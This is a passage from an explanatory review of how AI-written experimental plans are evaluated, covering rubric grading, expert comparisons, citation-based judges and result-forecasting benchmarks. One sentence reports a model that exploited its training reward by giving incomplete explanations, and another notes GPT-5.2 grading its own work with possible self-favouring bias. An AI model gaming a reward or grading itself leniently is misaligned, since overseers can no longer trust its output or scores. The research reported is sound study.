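All seven models did worse on datasets, baselines and metrics than on the three kinds of experiment, by an average of 2.78 points out of 15. Web search made no significant difference to the total score for five of the seven, and GPT-5.2's total dropped to 16.77. A more structured procedure, in which the model chose datasets and baselines before planning any experiments, raised GPT-5.2's total to 20.47. Even then, it scored 12.43 out of 15 on experiments and 8.04 out of 15 on datasets, baselines and metrics.

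### Poor choices or different ones?

*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* concludes that choosing datasets, baselines and metrics is the main obstacle for these models. However, its rubric marks those choices differently from the experiments. When GPT-5.2 scores the experiments, it treats names as placeholders. If the paper used ScanNet++, a collection of indoor scenes in 3D, and the model chose a similar collection called S3DIS, the main experiment keeps full marks. In the datasets part, the names count. A plan that misses all the paper's key datasets but chooses reasonable alternatives gets 1 point out of 5. (A dataset is key if the paper used it in the main experiment and at least two others.)

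If this rubric were applied to the deduplication experiment, with Penedo and colleagues' study as the reference, a plan with eight different benchmarks could get 1 point for datasets even if those benchmarks would detect the effect just as well. So even if the models chose as well as the original researchers, they would score lower on datasets than on experiments unless they made the same choices.

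The instructions also forbid models to propose datasets or baselines that first appeared in 2025 or later. This may lower the scores further, because a model that follows the instructions cannot propose any newer datasets or baselines that a paper used.

Still, the rubric doesn't explain all of the low scores. Some choices in a paper are hard to replace. If everyone in a field is trying to beat one method, a plan that leaves it out can't show that a new method is an advance. Plans can also contain clear errors, such as citing a dataset that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 triggered the rule on fatal flaws at a rate of 14% with web search, up from 7.67% without it.

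Experts could separate poor choices from different ones by rating every unmatched dataset and baseline, as they did for the unmatched experiments in AAAR-1.0. SCOPE's check on its judge, GPT-5.2, does not do this, because the human expert used the same rubric and had to deduct points for the same mismatches. Agreement between GPT-5.2 and the expert was 0.73 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest for baselines and datasets, where GPT-5.2 tended to be slightly stricter. These figures are probably a little high, because the developers revised the rubric and instructions until agreement was high enough, apparently using the same 60 plans.

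GPT-5.2 scored its own work as well as that of other models. It scored Claude slightly above itself in the basic test, but put itself first with the structured procedure, by 20.47 to 19.68. With margins this small, a slight bias toward its own style could determine the ranking. Newer models have since appeared, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI systems can do.

### Turning a paper into a rubric

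A rubric can ask for less than a match. A criterion such as "uses benchmarks on which models of this size score above chance" accepts many different benchmarks, while an answer key accepts only those in the paper. Writing good criteria for thousands of research goals by hand would take experts a very long time, so Goel and colleagues had language models extract them from papers:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and picks out up to three insights that were new to it.
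2. For each insight, it describes the researchers' goal as it stood before they had the insight. It also writes 15 criteria for a good plan and a summary of the paper's solution.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts each list to 10 criteria and keeps the best of the three sets.

One of the resulting goals is to improve the documentation of software tools automatically, so that language models can use the tools better. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as working without human help. The other five are not stated in the goal, such as the requirement that the method decide when to stop revising. One of them requires a trial-and-error procedure that imitates how people learn to use tools. That looks like the paper's own solution, and a plan that solved the problem in another way would lose the point. Extracted criteria can therefore penalize valid alternatives, as an answer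 key does, though less severely.

For each criterion, a grader checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which say, for instance, that a plan should be specific, well justified and efficient. The plan gets the point for that criterion only if the grader finds no violation, and its score is the share of points it gets.

Goel and colleagues used these scores to train Qwen3-30B, a fairly small language model. The model wrote eight plans for each goal, and an unchanged copy of it graded them. Only the copy could see the rubric. This relies on the idea that checking a plan against the rubric is easier than writing a plan without it, so a model can usefully grade itself. Long plans tend to meet more criteria, so they penalized any plan over 750 words.

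In trials with an even smaller model, training raised the share of criteria met from 12% to 30%, as graded by Claude 4 Sonnet. Training without the criteria taken from papers raised it to only 21%, and training without the general guidelines to 20%. The summaries of the papers' own solutions met 24%, less than the small model's plans after training. Goel and colleagues say that Llama-4-Maverick left important details out of the summaries. The score therefore depends on how much detail a plan includes, as well as on how good the design is.

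Training on medical papers also raised the larger model's scores on machine-learning goals by 15%. Much of what it learned must therefore be general, such as being thorough and specific. Too much training was counterproductive. After about 120 steps, the model's own grades kept rising but Claude 4 Sonnet's grades began to diverge from them, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

### What the expert comparison leaves untested

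The main evidence that this training works comes from 25 machine-learning experts. For each of 100 research goals, three of them compared a plan from the original model with one from the trained model, with 45 minutes allotted to each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The trained model's plans were rated 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

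| Question to the experts | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were more rigorous but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was bad at judging cost and effort, so training did little to discourage unnecessary steps.

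For 31 goals, all three experts preferred the trained model's plan, and for 2, all three preferred the original model's. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan whatever the goal, and the experts chose independently, we would expect about 34 and 3. The study is therefore good evidence that experts prefer the trained model's plans on average, but it gives much less reason to trust their verdict on any particular pair.

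Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the plans, so the answers about research outcomes are forecasts. Si and colleagues showed how inaccurate such forecasts can be. Because experts found the new plans less feasible, a student who followed one might finish less of it and get worse results. The study also compared only two versions of one model, so it can't show how either version's plans would compare with a researcher's own.

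The experts rated 84% of the rubric criteria as necessary for a good plan, which leaves one or two doubtful criteria in a typical list of ten. Their ratings don't show whether the list omits something important.

For medicine and the other sciences, the evidence of improvement comes entirely from rubric scores by three other language models. On the machine-learning plans, the majority verdict of such a panel agreed with the experts' verdict only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance:

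$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.297 corresponds to about 65% observed agreement. Nobody has measured the agreement in medicine, where running a flawed plan could hurt patients.

### When rubrics disagree

Medical researchers have used rubrics of this kind for decades. When they combine the results of many clinical trials, they often rate each trial on a quality scale and give more weight to the higher-scoring trials. In 1999, Jüni and others warned in *JAMA* that different scales, applied to the same trials, could lead to conflicting conclusions.

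*Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* reports a similar result for cancer treatment, based on applying four established scales to the trials in two reviews. All four scales had published evidence that they were reliable and valid. In the review of head and neck cancer, the number of treatment comparisons from "high quality" studies ranged from 2 to 14, depending on the scale. A three-item scale gave the lowest count, while a six-item version of the same scale and an unrelated scale both gave the highest. In the review of colon cancer, the count ranged from 0 to 9.

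Such disagreements can arise even when two rubrics contain the same criteria. Here are two invented rubrics for the deduplication experiment, each worth 10 points, and two plans.

| Criterion | Points in rubric A | Points in rubric B | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several training runs per condition | 5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| A check for leaked test questions | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| A full description of the procedure | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |

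Rubric A gives Plan 1 eight points and Plan 2 five, and Rubric B does the reverse. Which rubric is right depends on facts that neither contains. If scores vary a lot between training runs, Plan 2 is nearly useless because it has only one run per condition. If the effect is large enough, one run per condition is sufficient, and Plan 2's fuller description makes it easier to carry out correctly.

Giving every criterion the same weight can still rank a badly flawed plan above a sound one. With ten equal criteria, a plan that lacks a control condition but meets the other nine scores 90%, while a sound plan that misses two minor points scores 80%. SCOPE's zero for fatal flaws addresses this, but only for a few kinds of flaw and one part of the plan at a time. A grader could instead require every plan to meet certain criteria and add up points only for plans that do, but somebody would still have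 to decide which criteria to require.

### The case for rubrics

Even so, a developer who wants to train a model to plan experiments has few practical alternatives. Goel and colleagues' method uses eight plans for each of their 6,872 machine-learning goals, so one pass through the data requires about 55,000 grades. At the experts' pace of 45 minutes for two plans, one person would need more than 20,000 hours to grade them.

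Rubrics also make grading easier to repeat and to question. Two developers who use the same rubric and grader can compare their systems' scores and see which criteria account for any difference. Someone who disagrees with a criterion can remove it and recalculate the scores. None of this is possible with a reviewer's overall impression. However, a flawed rubric can lead graders to make the same mistake repeatedly.

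Rubrics are best at catching omissions. A single line requiring repeated runs could have spared Kirouane and Petrocheilos weeks of interpreting noise. A human reviewer might also have noticed the missing repeats, but reviewers can forget to look, and a rubric applies the same check to every plan.

They would not have learned from that line how many runs they needed, because that depended on noise they had not yet measured. A better criterion would require a few pilot runs to estimate the noise, then a sample size based on that estimate. A grader can check a written plan for both steps without guessing how noisy the scores will be.

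## Using expert judgement and later reception as the answer

Some journals decide whether to publish a study before it has been run. In this format, called a registered report, researchers submit their question, any preliminary evidence and the methods they intend to use. Reviewers judge how much the question matters and how good the methods are. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the findings, whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check only whether the researchers did so and interpreted the results responsibly. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 295 journals had adopted the format by June 2021, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences.

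Reviewers of a registered report judge the plan before there are any results, so a disappointing result can't lower their assessment of it. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers and found that positive results were more common in the ordinary papers.

Registered reports also seem to be better papers. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each reviewer rated one registered report and one matched paper on eight criteria after reading the introduction and planned methods, on seven more after reading the results, and finally on four for the paper as a whole. Registered reports had the higher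 average on all 19 criteria, with a substantial advantage in the rigour of the methods and analysis and in overall quality, but only a slight one in the novelty of the question.

The study suggests that experts can improve a design on paper, but it doesn't show how well they can rank designs. Nobody assigned studies to the registered report format at random, as the Center for Open Science points out, so careful researchers may choose it more often. Reviewers of a registered report can also ask for changes while there is still time to make them, so a panel that couldn't tell good plans from bad ones might still improve the papers by giving useful advice. And because the comparison includes only plans that reviewers approved, it can't show how many good plans they turned away.

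### Finished papers with the results removed

Testing a model judge takes many labelled plans, including bad ones, but journals publish only the registered reports they approve. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived 1,099 plans from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, from 2022 to 2026. ICLR's reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. Ho and colleagues labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4 and unsound if it was at most 2. They dropped papers that scored in between, along with those whose reviewers disagreed widely or lacked confidence, which left 641 sound papers and 458 unsound ones. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results, and other models checked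 the extracted claims against the original paper.

Ho and colleagues asked 12 language models to classify the proposals. With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, which instructed them to reject any proposal that was not clearly rigorous, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 with the standard prompt, rejected every sound proposal with the stricter one.

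A grader that can tell sound designs from unsound ones should approve the sound ones much more often. The gap between the two approval rates was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. On average, the strict prompt made the models approve fewer designs but didn't make them better at telling sound designs from unsound ones.

Suppose a laboratory receives 100 proposals, of which 40 are sound. With the standard prompt, it would approve about 37 of the sound proposals and 44 of the unsound ones, 81 in all. With the strict prompt, it would approve about 14 sound and 12 unsound ones. The table also includes two of the better individual results and a rule that approves any proposal above a certain length.

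| Grader | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Approved out of 100 | Share of approved that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, average of 12 models | 91.8% | 74.0% | 81 | 45% |
| Strict prompt, average of 12 models | 36.2% | 19.9% | 26 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 51 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66.4% | 27.8% | 43 | 61% |
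| Approve the longer proposals | 63.3% | 41.5% | 50 | 50% |

If the laboratory can run only 20 experiments, picking them at random would give it about 8 sound ones. Picking from the proposals the standard prompt approved would give 9, and picking from those the strict prompt approved would give 11. The gain is small, and with the strict prompt the laboratory would never look at about 26 of the 40 sound proposals. The rule about length separates the two groups slightly better than the average model does, but it has an unfair advantage because Ho and colleagues used the labels to set its cut-off.

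These shares also depend on how many of the proposals are sound. If only 10 of the 100 were sound, 12% of the standard prompt's approvals would be sound, and 17% of the strict prompt's.

### Whether the labels reward good results

ICLR's reviewers had read the whole paper. A convincing result may have made them think better of the design, and the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in students could affect reviewers too. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and planned experiments alone, with one researcher for each proposal. The percentages they report imply these counts:

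| | Expert who saw only the plan: sound | Expert who saw only the plan: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who saw the full paper: sound | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers who saw the full paper: unsound | 17 | 191 |

The two sets of labels agree on 260 proposals, or 80%, which gives a kappa of about 0.53. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary proposals, because Ho and colleagues had already removed the borderline cases.

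In most of the disagreements, the experts were harsher than the reviewers. They rejected 50 of the 119 plans that the reviewers considered sound, and approved 17 of the 208 that the reviewers considered unsound. Good results could have swayed the reviewers. The full papers may also have contained details of the method that the extracted plans lacked, and some of the experts may have been wrong. These counts aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations.

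Model judges appear about equally lenient whether the labels come from reviewers or experts. On these 327 proposals, the standard prompt produced 65.3% false approvals according to the reviewers' labels and 64.8% according to the experts'. The leniency is therefore unlikely to be caused by the reviewers having seen the results.

One can also score the experts as graders against the reviewers. The experts approved 58% of the sound plans and 8% of the unsound ones, a gap of 50 points. On the same proposals, the models' average gap was 18 points with the standard prompt and 11 with the strict one. GPT-5.4's gap was 29 points with the standard prompt. So the written plans contained information that the experts could use and the models mostly missed. Ho and colleagues caution that their annotations don't establish how well people can do at this task, and a single opinion on each proposal is weak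 evidence for a comparison.

Part of the models' leniency may come from the wording of the question. The standard prompt mixes importance with soundness: it describes a "high" proposal as a strong scientific contribution and a "low" one as weak, and it counts a trivial hypothesis against a proposal. A model could reasonably approve an important idea with a mediocre design, and the prompt doesn't let it rate the two separately.

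Other explanations have little support. Memory of the papers is an unlikely cause, since the models did no better on submissions from 2026, which were probably too recent for their training data. Hiding the names of methods changed the averages by about one point. Even at its strictest setting, an evaluator that searched earlier literature approved 66% of the unsound proposals and 73% of the sound ones in a set of 396. The strict prompt's rejections of sound work also look like real mistakes, because the models still rejected 61% of the sound group when Ho and colleagues restricted it to papers that ICLR had selected for a talk or other distinction.

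### Planting a flaw

An evaluator can avoid relying on anyone's opinion by damaging a good plan on purpose. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from a different field, but kept the hypothesis. In the deduplication experiment, this would be like asking the same question about language models but measuring the result on photographs of birds. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of the original proposals and only 1 of the damaged ones.

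The test shows that GPT-5.4 reads the experiment and can reject a plan that makes no sense. But this mismatch is much cruder than the flaws that got real papers low scores. Ho and colleagues plan to plant subtler ones, such as missing baselines and data leakage. Planting a flaw is useful because the evaluator knows it is there. However, the original plan might contain other flaws, so the test can measure how well a judge detects added flaws but can't show that the plans the judge approves are sound.

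The models' written explanations suggest why they miss subtler problems. One proposal claimed that a speech-processing system trained on sound and video, but later given only one, would be accurate and use little computation. GPT-5.4 flagged that the plan did not measure computation despite this claim, but still approved it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models detect some weaknesses but give too much credit for familiar benchmarks, baselines and ablations. If so, a developer might get better results by asking a model whether the plan tests each claim than by asking for a stricter overall verdict.

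### Asking experts which proposal they prefer

Researchers often find it easier to say which of two proposals is better than to decide whether one is sound. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 such comparisons from 105 computer scientists. Each AI system received the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a real paper and proposed a new method based on them. An expert in the area then compared two proposals without knowing which systems had written them, and could choose either one, call a tie or say that both were bad.

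Chen and colleagues turn these choices into a rating *s* for each system, using a standard formula for the probability that system *i* beats system *j*:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

They then rescale the ratings to the Elo scale used in chess. The agent AI-Researcher, running on the language model DeepSeek V3.2, scored 1276.5 for overall quality, while DeepSeek V3.2 alone scored 1099.5. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the agent should win about 73% of comparisons with the model alone, counting a tie as half a win.

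Two experts who compared the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, which is better than it looks because ties were allowed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61. The ranking of systems was much more stable than the individual verdicts. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it using a random half of the experts, its average correlation with the full ranking was 0.98. Averaging over thousands of votes removes a lot of random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the experts share, such as overrating ambitious proposals.

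Chen and colleagues also tested 14 language models as judges. The best reached 72.56% agreement with the experts on overall quality, using a measure they call soft accuracy. The models had particular trouble judging feasibility, which was also where the experts agreed least with each other.

### TASTE

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to identify when expert preferences are reliable enough to serve as an answer key. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and concerns proposals for AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks from AI systems. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

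Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two members of the other pair, because agreement between two people who had discussed their scores would not be independent confirmation.

The first scores were close to useless as labels, since researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement reached 68%. The improvement came from the combination:

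| Judgements counted | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

The rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance, because the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Discussion plausibly helps, since transcripts show that some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work, which discussion can't settle.

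Baig and colleagues built their final test from pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Many of these combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate how well an expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. This matched the label 77% of the time in the 85 pairs that allowed the comparison. A more conventional method, using only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs.

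If the researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, 77% agreement means about 87% of the labels are right, so even a perfect judge would score only about 87%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the other 18 were indistinguishable from guessing. Even that score could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would be expected to score about 60%. But two other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and it reached 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time.

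Some of the models' errors had an identifiable cause. Baig and colleagues instructed both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models often chose on that basis anyway, particularly when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

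*TASTE* measures preference for whole proposals. An overall score of 5 means a proposal is comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher, so the score combines the importance of the problem, the value of the expected result and the quality of the approach. The researchers scored the approach separately, but the labels come from the overall score. A model could do well by learning which problems the ten researchers care about, even if it knew little about experimental design.

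Nobody ran the proposals either, so the labels don't measure how good the research would have been. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Filtering also removes the close calls, on which experts disagree about as often as they agree. A laboratory choosing among several reasonable designs faces mostly close calls like these. A judge that reached 77% on the 92 pairs would have shown that it can recognise clear differences, but its accuracy on the excluded pairs would still be unknown.

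### Citations and acceptance

An evaluator can wait and see how a whole field treats the work instead of asking a few experts. Citations are the most common measure, since researchers tend to cite work they use. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and labelled the paper with significantly more citations in each pair as the better one. They trained language models to pick the better paper from the titles and abstracts.

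The best trained model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for the much more capable GPT-5.4. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order of the pair was reversed. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also chose the paper with the better ICLR review scores 88.5% of the time, and the one that attracted more attention online 86.3% of the time.

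A paper's title and abstract clearly help predict how other researchers will respond to it. They are unlikely to do so by showing the quality of the experimental design, because an abstract rarely gives the number of runs, the controls or the decision rule. In one example, the model favours a paper on a method for training language models because the topic is broadly useful and likely to stay important. Those are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they would apply equally if the experiments were poor. Penedo and colleagues' paper on web text offers a dataset that others can download, so people who use the data have a reason to cite the paper whatever they think of its comparisons. A careful ten-model experiment showing that deduplication makes no difference would probably get far fewer citations.

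Citations can also reflect an academic's fame or a topic's popularity. To control for these, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic and, separately, papers on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the model had learned more than fame and popularity. Tong and colleagues concede that these controls can't remove every bias and that important work sometimes goes uncited for years.

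Tong and colleagues defend using citations on the grounds that good taste in science is a shared standard. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. A citation count pools the decisions of many more researchers than a panel does, over a much longer period. It is also free, and no panel could label 720,000 pairs. This is a reasonable case for using citations to measure impact. Tong and colleagues don't claim that citations measure the quality of a design, and they list judging the feasibility of experimental designs as future work.

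They also used the trained judge to reward a second model for proposing ideas. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so there are no citations to check these preferences against.

*TastyBench* (2025), an early-stage project on research judgement in language models, uses how quickly a paper gains citations as its measure. It found that leading models were quite bad at predicting this from summaries. One likely reason for the difference from Tong and colleagues' results is that they kept only pairs with a clear gap in citations, which are easier to judge. *TastyBench* uses this measure to identify projects that speed up progress in AI, but describes it as probably flawed.

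Conference acceptance comes sooner than citations but has similar problems. Reviewers consider a paper's results, writing and novelty as well as its design. For this reason, Ho and colleagues avoided acceptance decisions and used only the soundness scores.

### Resemblance to later papers

A new proposal has no citations. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, gets around this by giving it the citations of papers that resemble it. An AI system proposes ideas using only literature from before June 2023, and a program looks for similar papers among 27,589 published between then and December 2025. Each paper *p* has an impact score:

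$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

Here ĉ is the number of citations, scaled so that the most-cited paper gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0, and *v* is 1 if one of seven leading conferences published the paper and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the score of its highest-scoring match, or zero if no paper is similar enough.

Jiang compared 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature with 100 from the same language model without search. The ideas generated with search averaged 0.297 on *HindSight*, and the others averaged 0.119. A model judge gave the two groups nearly equal scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas generated with search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on *HindSight*, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. But an idea that really is new would also resemble few later papers,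 so the correlation can't show whether the ideas rated novel were new or only sounded new.

The score depends heavily on whether a paper was accepted at a leading conference. An accepted paper gets 0.4 even if it is the least cited in the pool, while a paper published elsewhere would need about two-thirds as many citations as the most-cited paper to match that. The median idea in the better group scored 0.403, so a typical score in that group shows little more than that similar work appeared at a major conference.

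The language model's training data also ran to December 2023, six months past the intended literature cutoff. The data could therefore have included some of the papers the model was meant to anticipate, although Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin. Jiang's example of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a paper on image generation with 1,397 citations that came out in August 2023. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so the overlap may not explain the difference between them, but it makes any claim about foresight doubtful.

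Even with clean dates, similarity to a later paper would reveal little about experimental design. The program compares a description of the problem and method with a title and abstract. Two plans to test deduplication, one with ten models and one with two, would match the same papers and get nearly the same score. Jiang accepts that the method undervalues ideas that open an entirely new direction, and defends this as a fair tradeoff for measuring whether an idea anticipates real trends. He adds that a zero doesn't mean an idea is bad, because perhaps nobody pursued it in those 30 months.

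Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, set narrower questions. In each of their 500 tasks, an AI system must forecast which research direction will gain momentum, identify the main obstacle in an area, rank research options for a team, or choose a suitable venue for a project. Many tasks accept several answers. The system may consult only papers from before a cut-off date, and later papers supply the answers. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses about unforeseeable events, Tian and colleagues built the tasks from trends already visible at the cut-off, and people checked each task. This is a better safeguard than most such tests can offer, because it addresses whether anyone could have known the answer at the time.

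*ForeSci* still rewards agreement with where the field went. Researchers may crowd into a direction because funding is available or a new tool makes it easy, and a neglected direction might have taught them more. None of the four kinds of task requires a full experimental design, but one result is relevant to planning. Agents often cited relevant evidence and then drew the wrong conclusion about what to work on, an error that a grader that rewarded well-chosen references would have missed.

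Grading against later papers can also reward vagueness. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) counts how often a model's forecasts match later publications, and one of the higher-scoring models, Qwen2.5, also made broader forecasts. A stricter matching rule did not settle whether its score reflected better foresight or just broader forecasts. A proposal to "improve the quality of training data" will match dozens of papers in any year, whereas a plan to train ten models with and without near-identical documents might match none. The study recommends comparing forecasts that are equally specific and recording them before the target papers appear. Recording forecasts in advance would also rule out the leak in *HindSight*, but every grade would take months or years.

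## Predicting the result instead of obtaining it

Citations and follow-up papers take years to appear, but an experiment has a result as soon as somebody runs it. An evaluator can collect finished experiments, hide their results, ask a language model or a person to forecast them from the descriptions, and count how often the forecasts are right. A good forecaster could then screen new proposals so that nobody has to run the weak ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests forecasts of how a training run will develop, lists earlier tests of this kind in neuroscience, social science and machine learning.

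The hidden result is the ground truth for the forecast. If a forecaster predicts that deduplication will raise accuracy and it does, the forecast was right, whatever anyone thinks of the design. Chance can affect the result of a single run, so even an ideal forecaster would miss some results. An accurate forecast mostly doesn't show that the design is good.

### Choosing, ranking and estimating

The simplest task is to pick the better of two options. It is scored by accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Some evaluators, like Tong and colleagues, present the options in both orders and count an answer as correct only if it is right both times. A model that guesses independently each time then scores 25%.

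A laboratory with twenty proposals needs a ranking. Spearman's rank correlation compares the predicted order with the actual one:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of options and *d* is the gap between an option's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. Suppose a forecaster ranks five changes to the training text as A, B, C, D, E, and the true order is B, A, C, E, D. Four of the changes are one place off, so ρ is 0.8. If the laboratory can test only a few changes, it mainly needs those few to include a very good one. Regret measures this as the shortfall in the gain achieved, whereas in BoxingGym it is the shortfall in information.

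Predicting a number is harder still. Two measures of accuracy are the average size of the error and R², the share of the variation in the actual results that a straight-line relation with the predictions explains. A forecaster who always predicts half the true gain ranks every option correctly and has an R² of 1, but gets every number wrong.

### Pairs of published ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can read descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and predict which one won on more of the benchmarks. Each pair came from a paper that compared the two methods. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It correctly predicted the winner in 77% of 1,585 later pairs.

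Wen and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored about 52% without the training, and that other leading models of the time did no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order of the options, so a model that answered consistently on 80% of the pairs, and was right on 65% of those, would also score 52%.

A model trained on the paper could recall which idea had done better instead of predicting it. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues included in each test pair at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, which they give as the end of GPT-4.1's training data, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 35 ideas from a study in which researchers had carried out the projects but published nothing about them, and its accuracy was 63.6%.

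The system may have scored below 77% on the unpublished projects because they were harder to predict, or because something about published work had been helping it. The first explanation is plausible because the system scored 64.4% on 45 published pairs in natural language processing, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset. The score on the unpublished projects is also imprecise. Even if the 35 ideas gave 35 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way.

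A forecaster could also do well on published pairs by spotting which of the two ideas is the paper's own, because researchers seldom publish a method that lost to its baselines. Wen and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy between pairs the newer idea won and pairs the older idea won, and found it similar. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system either, though the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

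Five researchers with experience of the topic also judged each of the 45 pairs. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs, while the system was right on 29. If the researchers and the system made unrelated errors, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The result is better evidence that experts find the task very hard than that the system outperforms them.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried the same thing with a much smaller model. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. After training on most of these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. Before training, the small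 model scored between 20% and 30% (the paper gives both figures). Guessing would score about 50%, so a result this low suggests inconsistent or unusable answers more than a consistent preference for the worse idea.

A version that explained its reasoning before answering was right 71.35% of the time, so readable explanations somewhat reduced accuracy. Mule and colleagues also found that when they tried to train the reasoning with reward alone, without first showing the model examples, the model exploited the reward and gave incomplete explanations.

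Leaderboards supply many comparisons with little effort, but their entries often come from different papers, and one group may have used more computing power or prepared its data differently. Wen and colleagues therefore compared only methods from the same paper. Mule and colleagues also didn't divide their main data by date, so some of the test ideas may have appeared in the model's training data. They built a second test from 705 pairs outside language processing, all with results from 2024 or later, and borrowed another from Wen and colleagues. They report that the model's skill carries over to both.

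### Agents that predict before they run

Scientific agents often write many versions of a program and run each one to see how well it does. For *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 such programs, written by agents for 26 data-science tasks, and formed 18,438 pairs. A language model is given the task, both programs and a short report on the data, and predicts which program will do better. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always picked the more complicated program was right 50.8% of the time.

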